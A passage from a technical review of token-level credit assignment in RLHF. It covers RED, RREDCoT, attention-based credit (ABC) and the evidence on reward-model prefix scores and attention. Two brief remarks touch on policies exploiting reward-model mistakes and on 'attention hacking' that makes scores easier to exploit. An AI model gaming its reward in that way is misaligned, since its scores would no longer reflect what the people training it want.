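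Align-RUDDER, which Ren and colleagues mention, uses expert demonstrations to learn from fewer episodes. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) cites an extension of least-squares decomposition that assigns rewards to intervals of time instead of single steps.

### Using the reward model as the predictor

RUDDER has to train an LSTM because an Atari game provides no forecast of its final score. In RLHF, the return comes from a reward model, which can also produce an output for any prefix of the response. RED therefore applies RUDDER's difference rule to the reward model's outputs and trains no new network. It also needs no final correction, since the last output is the score itself.

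Li and colleagues place RED in the SDP framework, although text generation doesn't need the framework's extra generality. A more important difference from RUDDER is that RED's reward model isn't trained to forecast the return at tokens before the last. RUDDER trains its LSTM to forecast the return at every step, and its argument for using differences between forecasts assumes that the forecasts are good.

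### RREDCoT

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, June 2026) takes a different approach to the same quantity. It applies RUDDER's theory to the chain of thought that reasoning models write before their answer. Many developers train these models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, compares their rewards, and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

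The optimal reward is still a change in value, but estimating values by sampling is slow. Ielanskyi and colleagues generated 20 continuations from up to 40 points in each response to 500 mathematics problems, which took about 80 GPU-hours. RREDCoT avoids the sampling by asking how likely the model is to produce a known solution. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer.
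2. The algorithm splits the chain at markers such as line breaks, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token) until the desired number remains.
3. After each segment k, it computes the probability a_k that the model assigns to the reference answer and the probability b_k that it assigns to a reference solution. This requires running the model over existing text but no new generation.
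4. Segment k receives a share proportional to (a_k − a_{k−1}) + (b_k − b_{k−1}).

After a segment, a model can answer or continue thinking. The probability a_k estimates its chance of being right if it answers now, and the probability b_k is a proxy for the value of continuing. These calculations took about 0.3 GPU-hours on the same 500 problems.

The saving introduces a bias because RREDCoT counts only the reference solution, so it underestimates the value of a chain that is heading for the right answer by another route. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could then be nonsensical, but they consider such cases rare, partly because mathematics problems have unique solutions. However, a problem with one correct answer can have several quite different derivations. RREDCoT also needs a reference solution or a substitute for one, so it can't be applied directly to ordinary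 RLHF, where a prompt may have many good responses.

### The return-equivalence requirement

Ielanskyi and colleagues write the training update as a sum over tokens of

σ_t · A · ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t)

where A is the response's advantage and σ_t is the token's share. They require the shares to add up to 1, so that the redistribution is return-equivalent. GRPO meets the requirement with σ_t = 1/T.

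The shares in their main experiment may not add up to 1. They normalise them with the L1 norm, which ordinarily means dividing by the sum of the absolute values. Suppose three segments change the estimated value by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.6. Dividing by 0.9 gives shares of 0.22, −0.11 and 0.67, which add up to 0.78. The total is 1 only if no segment lowers the estimate, so two equally correct responses can receive different returns. In a smaller experiment they used a softmax, which makes every share positive and the total exactly 1, but then no segment of a successful response can be penalised.

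The paper also claims that several variants of GRPO violate the requirement and therefore change the optimal policy. BNPO divides by the number of tokens in the batch, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum number of tokens, so the shares within a response don't add up to 1. The paper offers no proof beyond RUDDER's theorem, which is about rewards, whereas σ_t multiplies the gradient directly.

The distinction reverses the conclusion for Dr. GRPO. In the exact policy gradient, every token carries the full advantage of its response. Dr. GRPO divides every term by the same constant, which makes the steps smaller but doesn't change the optimum. GRPO divides by the response's length T, so its update follows the gradient of A/T instead of A, and a correct response of 100 tokens counts ten times as much as an equally good one of 1,000 tokens. GRPO's weighting can therefore change the best policy,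 even though it satisfies the requirement. BNPO's divisor varies only between batches. Multiplying the gradient by a token's own reward is justified when the expected later rewards are zero, as in RUDDER's optimal redistribution, but uniform shares don't have this property.

### RREDCoT's results

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts per question on three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

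| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.2% | 42.9% | 26.7% |
| GRPO | 85.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| RREDCoT | 90.8% | 58.3% | 47.5% |

RREDCoT also scored about 2 points higher than GRPO on each of two other mathematics benchmarks. An AIME set has only 30 questions, so the largest gap in the table amounts to fewer than two questions, and the authors give no error ranges. Their training runs with redistribution took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as those without. RREDCoT also used worked solutions that GRPO didn't, and no control run separates the benefit of that extra information from the benefit of placing the reward well.

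The smaller experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, using the model's own answers as references, and compared it with other researchers' published models, which were trained with GRPO on a similar dataset. RREDCoT scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on two. Its largest lead was on AMC 2023, another competition set (80.0% against 72.5%).

Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that RREDCoT's credits correlated fairly well with the values they had estimated by sampling, especially late in the chain. Credits from removing a segment or from gradients correlated strongly with each other but measured something different from the sampled values. They speculate that weights based on attention would be equally unhelpful for training. However, they tested removal and gradients on the language model's probabilities for its own text, which contain no information about whether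 the answer is right. ABC and SCAR analyse a reward model, whose output is the reward itself, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

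## Scoring every prefix and rewarding the change

RED applies RUDDER's difference rule to the outputs of an ordinary reward model. This takes very little compute, but it depends on the reward model's scores for unfinished responses.

### One pass through the reward model

A reward model's transformer layers produce a vector called the hidden state at every token, and its final linear layer, the score head, turns the last of these vectors into the score. Li and colleagues apply the same head to the hidden states at all the earlier tokens, and pay token t the difference

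r_t = R(x, y_1…y_t) − R(x, y_1…y_{t−1})

The terminal reward already requires the pass that computes these hidden states, so RED adds only a small multiplication and a subtraction per token.

A single pass is enough to score every prefix only if the reward model is causal, meaning that the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the same property to score a mathematical solution after each step. Some researchers use encoders such as DeBERTa as reward models, but their hidden states also depend on later tokens, so RED would need a separate pass for every prefix.

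With a causal reward model, RED rewards each token by how much the score changes when that token is added to the prefix. These rewards satisfy the Markov property because the longer prefix in the formula contains the shorter one. Li and colleagues say that the rewards violate the property because the formula refers to two prefixes.

*Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, an anonymous journal submission that presents the same method, illustrates the split with the Mickey Mouse question. "Yes" gets 0.40 of the total score of 0.8, and the other twelve tokens share the rest, with rewards between −0.02 and 0.10.

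### The total and the potential

When the token rewards are added up, every intermediate score cancels:

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = R(x,y) − R(x,∅)

Here R(x,∅) is the head's output at the end of the prompt. With mixing weight α, the return is R(x,y) − αR(x,∅). The offset αR(x,∅) depends only on the prompt, so it leaves the best policy unchanged, as shown earlier.

RED is also a case of potential-based shaping. Start from the terminal reward and let Φ be αR(prefix) for an unfinished response and zero for a finished one. At γ = 1, adding Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) gives every token before the last α times the change in score. The last token gets

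R(x,y) − αR(x, y_1…y_{T−1})

which is exactly the mixture of RED's reward and the terminal reward. This potential is a function of the state alone, as the theorem requires.

Li and colleagues use the prefix score as the potential but don't set it to zero at the end of the response. Taken literally, this would add the final score a second time, giving a total of 2R(x,y) − R(x,∅) and weakening the KL penalty by half, but their reward formula counts the final score only once.

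Li and colleagues also claim an advantage for the leftover prompt score, R(x,∅). They compare it to an optimistic or pessimistic starting estimate, which encourages exploration on some prompts and caution on others. To test this, they spread R(x,∅) evenly over the response's tokens so that the total matched the terminal reward again. The average test score fell from 3.475 to 2.772. But the two versions scored almost the same on the training prompts, 3.345 and 3.339, so the prompt score made little difference to how well PPO maximised the reward. The gap on the test set could come from better generalisation or from chance, and a single pair of figures isn't enough to tell which.

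### The two-word response

In the example "not bad", the imagined reward model gives 0 to the empty response, 0 to "not" and +1 to "not bad". RED therefore gives "not" a reward of 0 − 0 = 0 and "bad" a reward of 1 − 0 = +1. This is the same as the terminal reward, and all the credit goes to "bad", which scores −2 on its own.

Rewarding "bad" makes sense here because PPO raises the word's probability after "not", where it is a good choice, without directly raising its probability as a first word. RED also never uses a score for "bad" alone, because "bad" isn't a prefix of this response.

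The zero for "not" is harder to defend. Suppose the policy starts with "not" half the time and otherwise answers just "bad". After "not", it writes "bad" 80% of the time and "good" 20% of the time, and "not good" scores −2. The average final score after "not" is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, and the average at the start is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.8. Rewards based on these averages would be:

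| Token | RED | Change in average final score |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | +1.2 |
| bad | +1 | +0.6 |

Choosing "not" made a good response much more likely, but RED's reward for that token doesn't reflect this because the reward model's output after "not" doesn't predict how the response will end.

### Results on questions and summaries

Li and colleagues tested RED on the language models LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the Nectar dataset, which contains questions with seven ranked responses each, and TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts to summarize. They set γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and β = 0.02, and used α = 1 except for LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 on TL;DR, where they used α = 0.5.

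The next table gives average test scores from the reward model, followed by GPT-4's comparisons of each trained model with the supervised model it started from. The GPT-4 lead is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Task and model | Score at start | Score, PPO | Score, PPO with RED | GPT-4 lead, PPO | GPT-4 lead, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | −1.845 | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
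| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 2.513 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | −1.014 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | −3.022 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED has the higher reward-model score in every row, but the size of the gain varies widely. On Nectar with LLaMA, RED improved on the starting model by about 60% more than PPO alone did. On TL;DR with the same model, it added 0.004 to PPO's gain of 0.269. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.004 means annotators would prefer RED's summary 50.1% of the time.

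GPT-4's judgments often don't match the reward model's scores. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, RED raised the score by 1.66 points but barely changed the margin of wins over losses in GPT-4's judgments, because wins and losses both rose by about 6 percentage points while ties fell. With LLaMA on TL;DR, the score hardly moved, but the margin more than doubled. GPT-4 isn't an independent judge on Nectar, since it also produced the rankings used to train the reward model.

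Direct comparisons between RED and ordinary PPO give smaller differences. With LLaMA on Nectar, GPT-4 preferred RED's response 33% of the time and PPO's 19.5%, with the rest tied. On TL;DR the split was 51.5% to 43.5%. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 comparisons per test. If so, the TL;DR result of 103 wins to 87 could easily arise by chance, but the Nectar result of 66 to 39 probably couldn't.

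Human judges also favoured RED. Twenty participants answered ten questions each, choosing the best of three responses. They chose RED's response in 42% of cases on Nectar and 46.5% on TL;DR, compared with 23.5% and 36.5% for PPO's.

In the learning curves on Nectar, RED pulled ahead of PPO early and kept improving while PPO levelled off, but RED's policy also moved much further from the reference model. Both methods have the same optimum at the same β, so RED may just have got closer to it in the time allowed. Comparing them at equal KL divergence would show whether RED also scores higher for the same drift.

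RLOO is an alternative to PPO that has no critic. It samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. With LLaMA, RED raised RLOO's test score from −0.079 to 0.253 on Nectar and from 0.202 to 0.205 on TL;DR. But on the training prompts, RLOO with RED scored lower than plain RLOO (0.298 against 1.264 on Nectar), so the test improvement didn't come from faster progress on the reward that RLOO was maximising.

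### Two rewards at once

SafeRLHF, the third dataset, has separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Li and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then applied RED to each. The paper's "reward shaping" method combines them by using half of the reward minus the cost as the training reward. Another method, which is Lagrangian, combines the two advantages with a weight that it adjusts during training.

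RED improved both scores under the Lagrangian method, with LLaMA and with LLaMA3. The combined reward gave mixed results. The last column here is half of the reward minus the cost, calculated from the reported averages:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, LLaMA | 1.675 | 0.674 | 0.50 |
| PPO with RED, LLaMA | 1.714 | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| PPO, LLaMA3 | 14.870 | −0.445 | 7.66 |
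| PPO with RED, LLaMA3 | 14.242 | −0.766 | 7.50 |
| RLOO, LLaMA | 1.326 | 0.852 | 0.24 |
| RLOO with RED, LLaMA | 2.270 | 2.049 | 0.11 |

RED did worse on the combined reward in two of the three cases. With LLaMA3, the responses became safer but less helpful than those of the starting model, which scored 14.423. With RLOO, they became more helpful but also more harmful, and the share the cost model classed as safe fell from 44% to 37%. Li and colleagues attribute this to RLOO's failure to distinguish the two objectives.

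### Scores for unfinished responses

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained on full responses can give any value to unfinished ones. The training loss depends only on the scores of finished responses, so changing the other scores doesn't affect it. The paper's extreme example is a reward model that outputs zero until the last token, where it outputs the correct score. This model fits the preference data perfectly, but RED would assign its whole reward to the last token, just as it was before redistribution.

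A real reward model might behave differently, because the same weights produce all its outputs, and text that reads well halfway through often reads well at the end. But the summarization reward model described earlier gives some reason to doubt this. If its output just before the end-of-sequence token was −5, RED would give a reward of 5.65 for ending the response, far more than the whole score of 0.65.

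Other evidence comes mostly from reward-guided decoding, which uses a reward model to steer a language model without retraining it. At each step, the algorithm adds a multiple of the prefix score to the log-probability of each candidate token. Researchers who study it therefore need to know whether prefix scores are meaningful.

Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two partial summaries looked more promising, and compared their choices with the reward model's. The model's choices matched theirs in 50% of cases when the summaries stopped at 25% of their length, 43% at half length, 50% at 75%, and 80% for complete summaries. The test used 40 pairs, only about ten per length.

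*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on a dataset of dialogues with human preferences. When the reward model scored only the first 5 tokens of each response, it gave the higher score to the response that annotators preferred in 57% of pairs. With the first 50 tokens, it did so in 60%. The paper compares these results with an ideal of 100%, which no scorer could reach. Suppose the best and worst responses both begin with "The" and a middling one begins with "A". A scorer that sees only the first word would have to rank "The" above "A" when comparing the best response with the middling one, and below "A" when comparing the worst with the middling one. Even the best possible forecast from five tokens would often be wrong, so we can infer little from the 57% about how much of the available information the reward model uses.

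Some results are more favourable. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) divided responses to 50 prompts into blocks of tokens and measured the correlation between the score so far and the final score. The correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Part of that rise is automatic, since a longer prefix contains more of the response. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that ordinary reward models stay accurate on semantically complete segments, and concluded that their scores on these segments approximate the average final score.

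RED, however, depends on differences between neighbouring prefix scores, which are much harder to estimate accurately than the scores themselves. Suppose each prefix score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two scores then has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the score rises by 3 points over 100 tokens, the average change per token is only 0.03. Errors at neighbouring prefixes are probably similar, which would reduce the noise, but a token boundary can also fall at a meaningless point within a word or phrase.

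*TreeBoN* (2024) reports such differences for whole sentences, using a reward model built on LLaMA3. In one response, the score rose by 3.70 at one sentence and fell by 2.66 at another. The paper calls scores for partial responses "chaotic and not accurate", and notes that a response with a low early score can finish with a very high one. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) found that a standard reward model's ability to separate correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems rose and fell as it was given more of each solution.

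Inaccurate prefix scores, like any poor potential, can slow learning but don't change the best policy. Li and colleagues found that RED still outperformed the terminal reward after they added noise to its token rewards.

They say they can't measure the accuracy of those rewards directly because there are no true token rewards to compare them with. But a researcher could measure the target for a prefix score by sampling many continuations of the prefix from the policy and averaging their scores, as Ielanskyi and colleagues did with mathematical solutions. Zhang recommends this kind of check, and treats critics and learned step rewards as proxies until they pass it.

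### What a prefix score should predict

For mathematical problems, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defines the quality of a prefix as the probability that the final answer will be correct. A reward model's score has no such obvious meaning on an unfinished response. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare three possible meanings in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*.

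A prefix could inherit the preference labels of the responses that contain it. Suppose the best response, A, shares its opening with two poor responses, and a fourth response, B, loses to A but beats both poor ones. The shared opening then wins only one of its three comparisons with B's opening, so it gets a lower score than B's opening even though it leads to the best response. The score depends on which responses are in the dataset.

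Each prefix could instead get the average score of its continuations under the reference model. In another example from Rashid and colleagues, one opening leads with equal probability to responses scoring 6 and −6, and a second always leads to a response scoring 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the opening of the best response again gets the lower score. They therefore prefer to give each prefix the score of its best possible continuation, which is 6 for the first opening.

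RLHF with a KL penalty calls for something in between. Adding up the probabilities of all continuations under the best policy shows that it ranks prefixes by

β log Σ π_ref(continuation | prefix) exp(R/β)

For the first opening, this value is 5.3 when β = 1, which is higher than the second opening's 4, and 1.7 when β = 10, which is lower. A small β brings the value close to that of the best continuation, and a large β brings it close to the average.

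RUDDER's optimal rewards use another average, taken under the current policy. At the start of training, the first opening leads to bad responses half the time, and lowering its probability would raise the expected score. As the policy learns to avoid the bad ending, the opening's value rises. A fixed reward model's prefix scores don't change with the policy, so even scores that were perfect when training began would become inaccurate.

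### Training the reward model on prefixes

To supply the missing training signal, Rashid and colleagues cut the responses in each preference pair to the same length, kept the original label, and trained the reward model on these shortened pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Ideally, the difference between two prefix scores then predicts which full response is preferred.

Reward-Augmented Decoding, a 2023 method by Deng and Raffel, instead trains the model to predict the full text's rating from every prefix, using a squared error. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) explains that each prefix's error is weighted in proportion to its length, so the weights for a four-token text are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Xie and colleagues also give short prefixes less weight, and they discard a shortened pair if a second reward model disagrees with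 its label.

In guided decoding, training the reward model on prefixes helped on some tasks. Rashid and colleagues raised the average score of summaries from 1.57 to 2.06 this way, while still choosing tokens greedily. In English-to-German translation, an ordinary reward model lowered the quality measure BLEU from 31.7 to 29.4, and the model trained on prefixes raised it to 33.2, although the error ranges overlap. On dialogue, greedy decoding scored −0.97 with either reward model.

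These gains may not carry over to RED, because a wrong prefix score directly changes the next token in guided decoding but only adds noise to training in RED. The summarization model needed about two hours of extra training on four graphics cards, which is modest compared with the 22 hours that Li and colleagues report for reinforcement learning on the same task. But if RED relied on this extra training, it would no longer work with an off-the-shelf reward model.

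## Splitting the score by the reward model's attention weights

RED relies on scores for unfinished responses, which reward models aren't trained to produce. Attention Based Credit (ABC), from Chan and colleagues, needs only the score for the finished response. It splits that score across the tokens according to the attention weights the reward model computes while scoring the response.

### How ABC computes token rewards

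A transformer's attention layers pass information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. In each head, the token being updated has a query vector q, and every token i that it can draw on has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The head's weight on token i is

exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

where d is the dimension of the vectors. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and outputs the sum. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.

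The score comes from the hidden state of the final token, so ABC uses that token's weights on the rest of the text:

1. The reward model scores the finished response, which gives R(x,y).
2. ABC takes the final token's attention weights in the last layer and averages them over the heads.
3. It drops the weights on the prompt and divides the others by their sum. The resulting weights w_1 to w_T on the response tokens add up to 1.
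4. Token t receives αw_t R(x,y), and the last token also receives the remaining terminal reward, (1 − α)R(x,y).

The example response "not bad" scores +1. Suppose the last layer has two heads. One puts 10% of its weight on "not" and 10% on "bad", and the other puts 2% on "not" and 18% on "bad". Both put the rest on the prompt. The averages are 6% and 14%, which become 0.3 and 0.7 after step 3. With α = 1, "not" gets a reward of 0.3 and "bad" gets 0.7. With α = 0.5, they get 0.15 and 0.85.

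Unlike RED, ABC gives "not" a share of the credit. But ABC is a whole-response credit, so with the same weights, "not" would have received a reward of −0.6 if the policy had written "not good", which scores −2.

The method adds almost no computation because the reward model already computes the attention weights. It needs no extra training or second pass. The shares add up to R(x,y), so ABC is return-equivalent to the terminal reward for every α. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion through potential-based shaping.

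ABC requires the policy and the reward model to split text into the same tokens. If the policy writes "un" and "helpful" but the reward model treats "unhelpful" as one token, there is only one attention weight for the policy's two tokens. The terminal reward doesn't have this requirement, because it is a single number for the whole response, so the reward model can split the finished text differently. The requirement makes published reward models harder to use, and Chan and colleagues call for a way to transfer rewards between tokenizers.

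Another limitation is that every token's reward has the same sign as the whole score. If a good response contains one rude phrase, and the reward model attends most strongly to it, that phrase receives the largest positive reward. Chan and colleagues reply that a response with good and bad parts will tend to score near zero, so its token rewards will be small. This argument depends on the score's arbitrary zero point, since adding a constant c to every score adds cw_t to each token's reward, regardless of the token's quality. However, PPO compares rewards with the critic's predictions, so a token with a positive reward can still have a negative advantage. Chan and colleagues suggest that DeepLIFT, an attribution method that separates positive from negative contributions, could give more informative rewards, but it would need much more computation.

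### Results against the terminal reward

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO on three tasks, using the same PPO settings and KL target for both. In the first, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews. The reward model was another copy of GPT-2, trained on IMDb reviews labelled positive or negative, so its score measured sentiment and wasn't learned from human comparisons. In the second, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In the third, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

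The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | Terminal reward | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

These averages reflect both how fast a method learns and how high its reward gets. On film reviews, over ten runs, ABC reached PPO's best average reward in less than half as many steps and then exceeded it, with less variation between runs. On summaries, the intervals overlap. A review's sentiment often depends on a few words, whereas a summary's quality depends on what it covers, which may be harder to trace to single tokens.

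Chan and colleagues also varied α on the film-review task. The average reward rose steadily with α and was highest at α = 1. They caution that their optimality proof doesn't cover α = 1, though return equivalence still holds there.

To test the methods with longer delays, Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to have 20–30, 40–60, 90–110 or 140–160 tokens. PPO with the terminal reward became less stable as the reviews got longer, and some runs found a good policy and then lost it. The runs that didn't fail generally did as well as those with shorter reviews. ABC stayed stable at every length and earned higher rewards on the longer reviews than on the shorter ones. Other dense rewards also stayed stable, so this test doesn't show that attention put the reward in the right place. Chan and colleagues didn't search extensively for PPO settings, and they acknowledge that other settings might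 have prevented some of the failures.

Chan and colleagues evaluated the dialogue models with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges pairs of responses. The judge preferred ABC's response to ordinary PPO's in 69.32 ± 1.62% of comparisons. That margin of error is about what sampling the benchmark's 805 questions once would produce, so it doesn't reflect how much the result might change if the models were trained again. To fit this experiment on one graphics card, they compressed the models' original weights to 4 bits and trained only small added matrices. They describe the task as a proof of concept.

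Chan and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal KL divergence from the reference model, a comparison the RED results don't include. ABC had the higher reward at almost every divergence, so its advantage didn't come simply from moving further from the reference model. Ordinary PPO moved far away before coming part of the way back. They point out that this could trigger a rule that stops training when the divergence gets too large.

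In the dialogue task, the critic's loss was also much lower with ABC. Chan and colleagues attribute this to less noisy returns, which would let the critic learn faster and give PPO better advantage estimates. But part of the reduction would occur even if the critic's percentage error stayed the same, because ABC leaves less of the score to predict as the response goes on. Once half of the attention weight lies on tokens already written, only half of the score is still to come, and the same percentage error produces a quarter of the squared error.

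With faster optimization, the policy could also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. Chan and colleagues saw no more of this with ABC than with ordinary PPO, but say they haven't fully explored it.

### Using the policy's own attention

The policy is also a transformer, so its attention weights could be used in place of the reward model's. Chan and colleagues tested two versions of this, called ABC-D. One takes a weighted average of the policy's attention over the whole generation, and the other uses its attention when it predicts the final token. They expected both to do worse than ABC because the policy's attention has no direct connection to the score. But a capable language model might still give less weight to prepositions and filler words.

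On film reviews, both versions earned roughly the same reward as ordinary PPO but varied less between runs. ABC earned clearly more than either version, even though all three methods spread the same total over the response. This is evidence that the reward model's attention contains useful information about the score.

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) returns to the policy's attention, which it uses for mathematical reasoning. It averages attention over the middle third of the layers, uses the result to find tokens through which information flows to the final answer, and gives those tokens more weight in the GRPO update. This takes one extra pass through the model. Because the method traces a path to the answer, it doesn't rely on ABC-D's assumption that the most attended tokens are the most important.

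### The debate over attention as explanation

ABC assumes that a token with a high attention weight contributed a lot to the score. Researchers debated a similar assumption in 2019, when many papers used attention weights to explain neural networks' predictions.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and the change in the prediction when the word is removed. The tests mainly used bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. On IMDb reviews, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of attention weights was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with removal. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.37 means the two measures put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared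 with 50% by chance. Gradients and removal generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found another set that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. They concluded that we can't assume a highlighted word is responsible for the output.

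Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the tests with altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them by hand breaks a connection that training created. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text, which makes it easy to find some that work. And the existence of a second explanation doesn't necessarily make the first one false.

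Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the original with very different attention. This was possible, though the differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace had found. They then used each network's attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores on IMDb, where F1 is a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1:

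| Source of the weights | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different attention | 0.700 |

The original weights were therefore useful outside the network that produced them. This test is the closest to what ABC does, since ABC also uses one model's attention to train another. But a weight can be useful without accurately measuring a word's contribution. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its prediction. They warn researchers against treating attention as the only true explanation. ABC can tolerate some inaccuracy because the total reward stays the same, but less faithful weights add more noise to the token rewards.

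### What the weights leave out

An attention weight determines how strongly a head includes a token's value vector, but not what that vector does to the score. Leaving aside the processing that follows the attention layer, token i contributes roughly

Σ_h u_{h,i} (g_h · v_{h,i})

to the score through the last layer, where u_{h,i} is its weight in head h, v_{h,i} is its value vector, and g_h is the direction in which that head's output raises the score. ABC keeps the weights and drops the part in brackets, which can be large, zero or negative. Suppose there is one head, and token A has a weight of 0.6 and a value term of 0.1, while token B has 0.1 and −5. Their contributions are +0.06 and −0.5. If the whole response scores above zero, ABC nevertheless gives A six times B's reward and makes both rewards positive. Averaging over heads loses more information, since a head that hardly affects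 the score counts as much as one that decides it. Chan and colleagues say they would look more closely at individual heads if these turned out to specialise.

By the time the final token reaches the last layer, earlier layers have already added information from the whole text to its hidden state. The last layer adds to that state without replacing it, so part of the score doesn't pass through the attention weights that ABC uses.

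The hidden states of the other tokens also combine several words by the last layer. In a causal model, the state at "bad" can represent the phrase "not bad", but the state at "not" can't include "bad", which comes later. A high weight on "bad" may therefore reflect the whole phrase. Jain and Wallace suspected that such mixing explained their weak correlations. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that keeps each word separate, the correlation with gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A large reward model mixes words over dozens of layers, so its last-layer weights are likely to correspond even less closely to single tokens.

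*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) concludes that attention shows where a model routes information but not how the model uses it. In its experiments, modern language models were told not to use a particular word. When the word was otherwise very likely, the models gave about 1.1% of their attention to its mention in the instruction if they then used the word, and 1.2% if they avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. This limitation also affects ABC's handling of "not bad", where the score depends on how one word changes the meaning of the other.

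### Where reward models attend

Some attention weights have little to do with meaning. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Transformers often learn to put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that token sometimes receives 20–50% of the total attention, even when it only marks the start of the text. The effect differs between heads. *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in one last-layer head of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in a first-layer head.

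ABC removes the most common sink when it drops the prompt, but it doesn't correct for other sinks, which can form at any position, including the start of the response or its final punctuation. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses a language model's attention to weight tokens when training directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. It found that the first few response tokens attracted a lot of attention but were usually unimportant opening phrases, so it reset those tokens to the average weight. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes other methods that move weight from sinks to more meaningful tokens.

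The most direct evidence about reward models comes from Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*. They trained a reward model from LLaMA-3.1-8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and measured its attention in groups of four layers. Depending on the group, 60–89% of the attention went to special tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text, 5–22% to the prompt and only 6–20% to the response. Their figures stop at layer 28 of 32, so the last layer could look different. If it is similar, ABC's weights come from the small share of attention that goes to the response, and step 3 multiplies them, along with any noise, by a factor of 5 to 17.

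The end-of-sequence token could also cause a problem, because the policy generates it and ABC therefore counts it as part of the response. If that token held 30% of the attention and the words of the response held 20%, the token would receive 60% of the score, and ABC would again be close to the terminal reward.

Dou and colleagues were mainly concerned that reward models neglect the prompt. When they removed the first 90% of its tokens, the model's accuracy on preference pairs fell only from 72.0% to 68.5%. In one case, they edited the prompt so that a good response no longer suited it, and the score rose from 2.87 to 2.95. The removal test somewhat supports ABC's premise, since the model paid little attention to the prompt and its accuracy fell little when most of the prompt was removed. However, the most relevant part of a prompt is usually at the end, and removing the first 90% leaves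 that part in place. With 97% removed, accuracy fell to 61.8%.

The neglect of the prompt would also limit ABC even if its weights were perfect. The weights would identify the tokens on which the reward model based its score, but an annotator who had read the whole conversation might have chosen others. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation* that misplaced attention also makes the score easier to exploit.

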